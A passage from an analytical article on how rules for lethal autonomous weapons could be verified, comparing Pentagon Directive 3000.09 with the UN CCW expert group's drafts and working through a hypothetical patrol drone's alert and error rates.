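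Independent testers are stretched as well. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) covers another GAO report, from June, on weapons the Pentagon buys through a fast-track process. The independent test office had only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes on its oversight list. Not all of these programmes involve autonomous weapons. The directive requires realistic tests whether or not the office oversees a weapon, but the office has to judge the results only for weapons on its list. For the rest, the service that wants the weapon may be the main judge of whether it passed.

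### The United Nations draft, measure by measure

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out the wording it had provisionally agreed on. The text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one campaigners prefer.

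The draft doesn't provide for international inspectors. States would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. Still, a rule that no inspector could check, even with full access, would be weak evidence of control.

The draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Before each mission, an inspector could ask for a written forecast of how many targets the weapon would probably attack, what kind they would be, and how likely the weapon was to hit something else. Afterwards, the inspector could compare the forecast with what happened.

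One good result would prove little, because a weapon with a 20% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle on each mission would still have about a 50% chance of completing three missions without hitting one. Comparing forecasts with results over a hundred missions would be informative, but only if somebody found out what the weapon had hit each time, which is hard to do behind enemy lines. The forecasts would also have to be for missions in the kind of place where the weapon will be used next.

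Most limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks are easy to check. An inspector can count the missiles on board, measure how long the fuel lasts, and order the weapon to leave its area to see whether it stays inside. But the software enforces the boundary using its own estimate of the weapon's position. If a false GPS signal shifts that estimate by 2 kilometres, the weapon can attack well outside its area while its log shows it inside. The inspector would therefore have to repeat the boundary test with false signals.

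Limits on the type of target are the hardest of the four to verify, because they depend on how well the software recognises objects. The inspector would need hundreds of trials, with decoys, bad weather and civilian vehicles that look military.

The draft rules out significant changes to a weapon's mission parameters without human involvement, including changes the weapon makes by learning during the flight. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the software and mission settings before take-off and compare it with one taken after landing. If even one character in the files had changed, the fingerprints would differ, and the inspector could ask who had approved the change. This check would work well even for a neural network that nobody understands.

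However, a weapon can do something unexpected without changing any of its settings. The image classifier that misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf had not changed its settings. The word "significantly" is also undefined. In addition, an operator who presses "accept" on a change without reading it has technically intervened.

An inspector can test **timely deactivation** with little more than a stopwatch. A stop command is timely if it takes effect before the harm occurs. If a missile takes 10 seconds to reach its target and needs 4 seconds to respond to an abort command, the operator must send the command within the first 6 seconds. The inspector should also repeat the test with the radio link jammed.

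But the wording leaves a gap. States should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying or deactivating itself. Read literally, this wording would allow a weapon that nobody could stop, provided it switched itself off at the end of a six-hour patrol.

States should train operators to understand the weapon, give them displays they can understand and reduce automation bias. Certificates would show that training took place, but a better check would be to include wrong targets in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. If they approve 30 out of 100 wrong targets, their presence at the console is weak evidence of control, even if they are certified.

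The draft uses "should" for nearly all of these measures. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate is absolute, but an inspector would find it the hardest rule to apply.

### Is predictability a legal term?

In July 2026 the chair of the group circulated a draft report that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). This went further than the December text, which contained none of those words. Traceability here means roughly that somebody can reconstruct afterwards how the system came to do what it did.

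Delegates argued over the wording at the last session, from 31 August to 4 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, the British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers and governments use them widely. She wanted "sufficiently" in front of "predictable" and thought "traceable" could go because it was so close to "explainable". Australia, Singapore and Japan also asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". Australia argued that a weapon has to be predictable enough to inform human judgment, which is a more useful standard than predictability in general.

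Spain, Peru and Mexico wanted to keep the terms. Spain called them cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law, and Mexico saw them as a basis for human control and accountability. Ukraine supported "predictability" and "reliability". Its delegate called the paragraph common sense, because anyone responsible for such a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable. Ukraine uses AI-guided drones every day, so its support is some evidence that the requirement wouldn't make the weapons useless.

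The most careful answer came from Utrecht University, which also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security. Its delegate granted that predictability isn't a separate requirement in humanitarian law, but argued that other requirements depend on it. Before an attack, a commander has to take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and can't do either without some idea of what the weapon will do. The delegate accepted that the four words were vague and suggested writing what they mean into different parts of the text instead. Traceability, for example, would become a sentence asking states to keep operational logs.

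Britain is right that "predictability" has no precise legal meaning, but the same is true of many other words in the text, including "timely", "significantly" and "context-appropriate", which delegates kept using. Predictability would arguably be easier to measure than any of these, by comparing forecasts with results. The qualifier Australia wanted was sensible, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and a rule requiring perfect predictability would ban all of them.

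### What governments adopted

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 without any of the four words. According to Human Rights Watch, the group also removed references to design and development and a reference to ethical considerations, and the text now covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. The report still states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

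Dropping the four words may matter less than it seems, because if Utrecht's argument is right, a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee already breaks existing law, whatever the text calls it. Dropping design and development from the text could matter more for verification. An inspector can learn much more about a weapon from its test records, software and displays than from watching it in use, and engineers settle most of those before soldiers receive it. On this point the Pentagon's directive is now stronger, since it covers design, development and testing as well as use.

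The group did agree on a definition, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. The December text had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Under the looser wording, a distant sensor or a data-processing program might count as part of the weapon whenever it contributes to an attack. If the combination changes from one attack to the next, a reviewer can't always determine in advance what to review. Even a fixed combination can be hard to verify, as with the Navy's drone boats, which have control equipment from several companies.

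At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November, the countries that belong to the convention gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

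### The arguments for and against a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't ordered immediate negotiations. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It argues in a working paper that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because the machine would have to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. Such weapons could also spread to police forces and criminals.

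The Red Cross would also restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. The bus may be a lawful target when an officer plans the attack but be back in ordinary service, and therefore protected, when the weapon strikes. A tank's status is very unlikely to change in this way. Of all the proposals, this restriction may do most for predictability, because it removes targets whose status depends on facts the weapon can't detect.

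Campaign groups want binding rules that guarantee meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch argues that machines that select targets raise legal, ethical and security problems and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. It also worries about exports, because the United States loses exclusive control over a weapon once it leaves the country. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of such groups, considers the experts' text a good enough basis for negotiations.

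A growing number of governments agree. In September 2025, 42 of them delivered a joint statement at the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later 76 supported negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so these majorities can't force a treaty through. Many of the supporters also want to avoid losing three years of work, as the delegates of Spain and Panama made clear when they objected to late deletions.

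Human Rights Watch, a campaigner in this dispute, blames the United States and Russia, among others, for weakening the September report. But not every American amendment was an attempt to weaken the text. The British delegate supported several on the grounds that they stated the law more clearly, including one that linked accountability to automation bias.

Both governments have long maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. In the June memorandum, the White House also makes the strategic argument that competitors are building such weapons with little regard for human oversight, and that American forces must adopt AI faster. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". On this view, a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that comply with it.

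That concern is serious, because software is easy to hide. A state could show inspectors a drone that waits for approval and install different software the next day. But the argument is weaker against requirements such as predictability, which protect the user as well as civilians. An army that can't foresee what its weapons will do may shoot down friendly aircraft, as the US Army's Patriot batteries did.

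### One patrol drone under both sets of rules

A hypothetical drone carrying two missiles patrols an area of 20 by 10 kilometres for up to six hours, looking for military trucks. When it finds one, it alerts an operator, waits 15 seconds and fires unless the operator objects. It is an autonomous weapon under the directive because it chooses its own targets, and "military trucks" is a type of target rather than a specific group. Because it hunts trucks instead of defending a base, it needs both senior reviews unless it gets a waiver.

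| Question | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May it choose its own targets? | Yes, after two senior reviews | Yes, with context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| Must it have limits? | It must stay within the time and area the commander intended | States should limit targets, time, area and number of attacks |
| Must the operator be able to veto each shot? | No | No |
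| May it attack after losing its link? | Not specifically prohibited | Not specifically prohibited |
| Must anyone watch for changes in its surroundings? | Yes, through a monitoring arrangement | Users must be able to anticipate its effects in the circumstances |
| Who checks? | Pentagon officials | The state that uses it |

The 15-second wait goes beyond what either text requires. The remote operator from the first section needed nine seconds, so an attentive operator could stop a wrong attack with six seconds to spare. If one person supervises several drones and two alerts arrive together, the second objection would come after about 17 seconds, which is too late. Neither text limits the number of drones per operator, although a reviewer could refuse approval because one operator has too many.

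Suppose 50 military and 950 civilian trucks cross the area in a typical month. In tests, the software recognised 95% of military trucks and mistook 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. At those rates, it would raise about 57 alerts a month, about 10 of them (17%) for civilian trucks. The reviewers might accept this if operators reliably caught the mistakes.

Then the harvest begins, and 4,950 civilian trucks cross the area in a month. The software works as well as before, but it now raises 97 alerts, about 50 of them for civilian trucks. If the radio link is down a quarter of the time, about 12 of those wrong alerts come when no operator can object.

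The drone's test results haven't changed, and it has stayed within its area, its time limit and its list of targets, so a commander who relied on the original review would believe that it was under control. Under the UN draft, its use could become unlawful at harvest time, because the commander could no longer correctly anticipate its effects. Someone would have to notice the change, which is the purpose of the directive's monitoring arrangement. Simple monitoring would be enough here, since anyone counting the alerts would see that they have risen by 70%, even without knowing which trucks were civilian. The three officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

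The Red Cross's additions would help only in part. The drone would remain legal because its software targets army trucks, which are presumably military by nature, and because the truck triggers the attack, not its driver. The additions would, however, bar its owner from adapting it to target people or civilian trucks carrying ammunition.

Campaigners would probably insist that a person confirm each target, which would stop the drone from firing while its link was down. If the drone had no other mode, this requirement would also make it semi-autonomous under the directive and so exempt it from the senior review. A drone whose tired operator approves nearly every alert could then reach the battlefield with less scrutiny than one that selects targets on its own.

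To find out how well the operators were doing, an inspector would need a log showing the time of each alert, the image the operator saw, the response and the state of the link, and an independent record of what the missile hit. Utrecht's proposed sentence on operational logs would have covered most of this, but it would not have obliged a state to show the log to anyone else.
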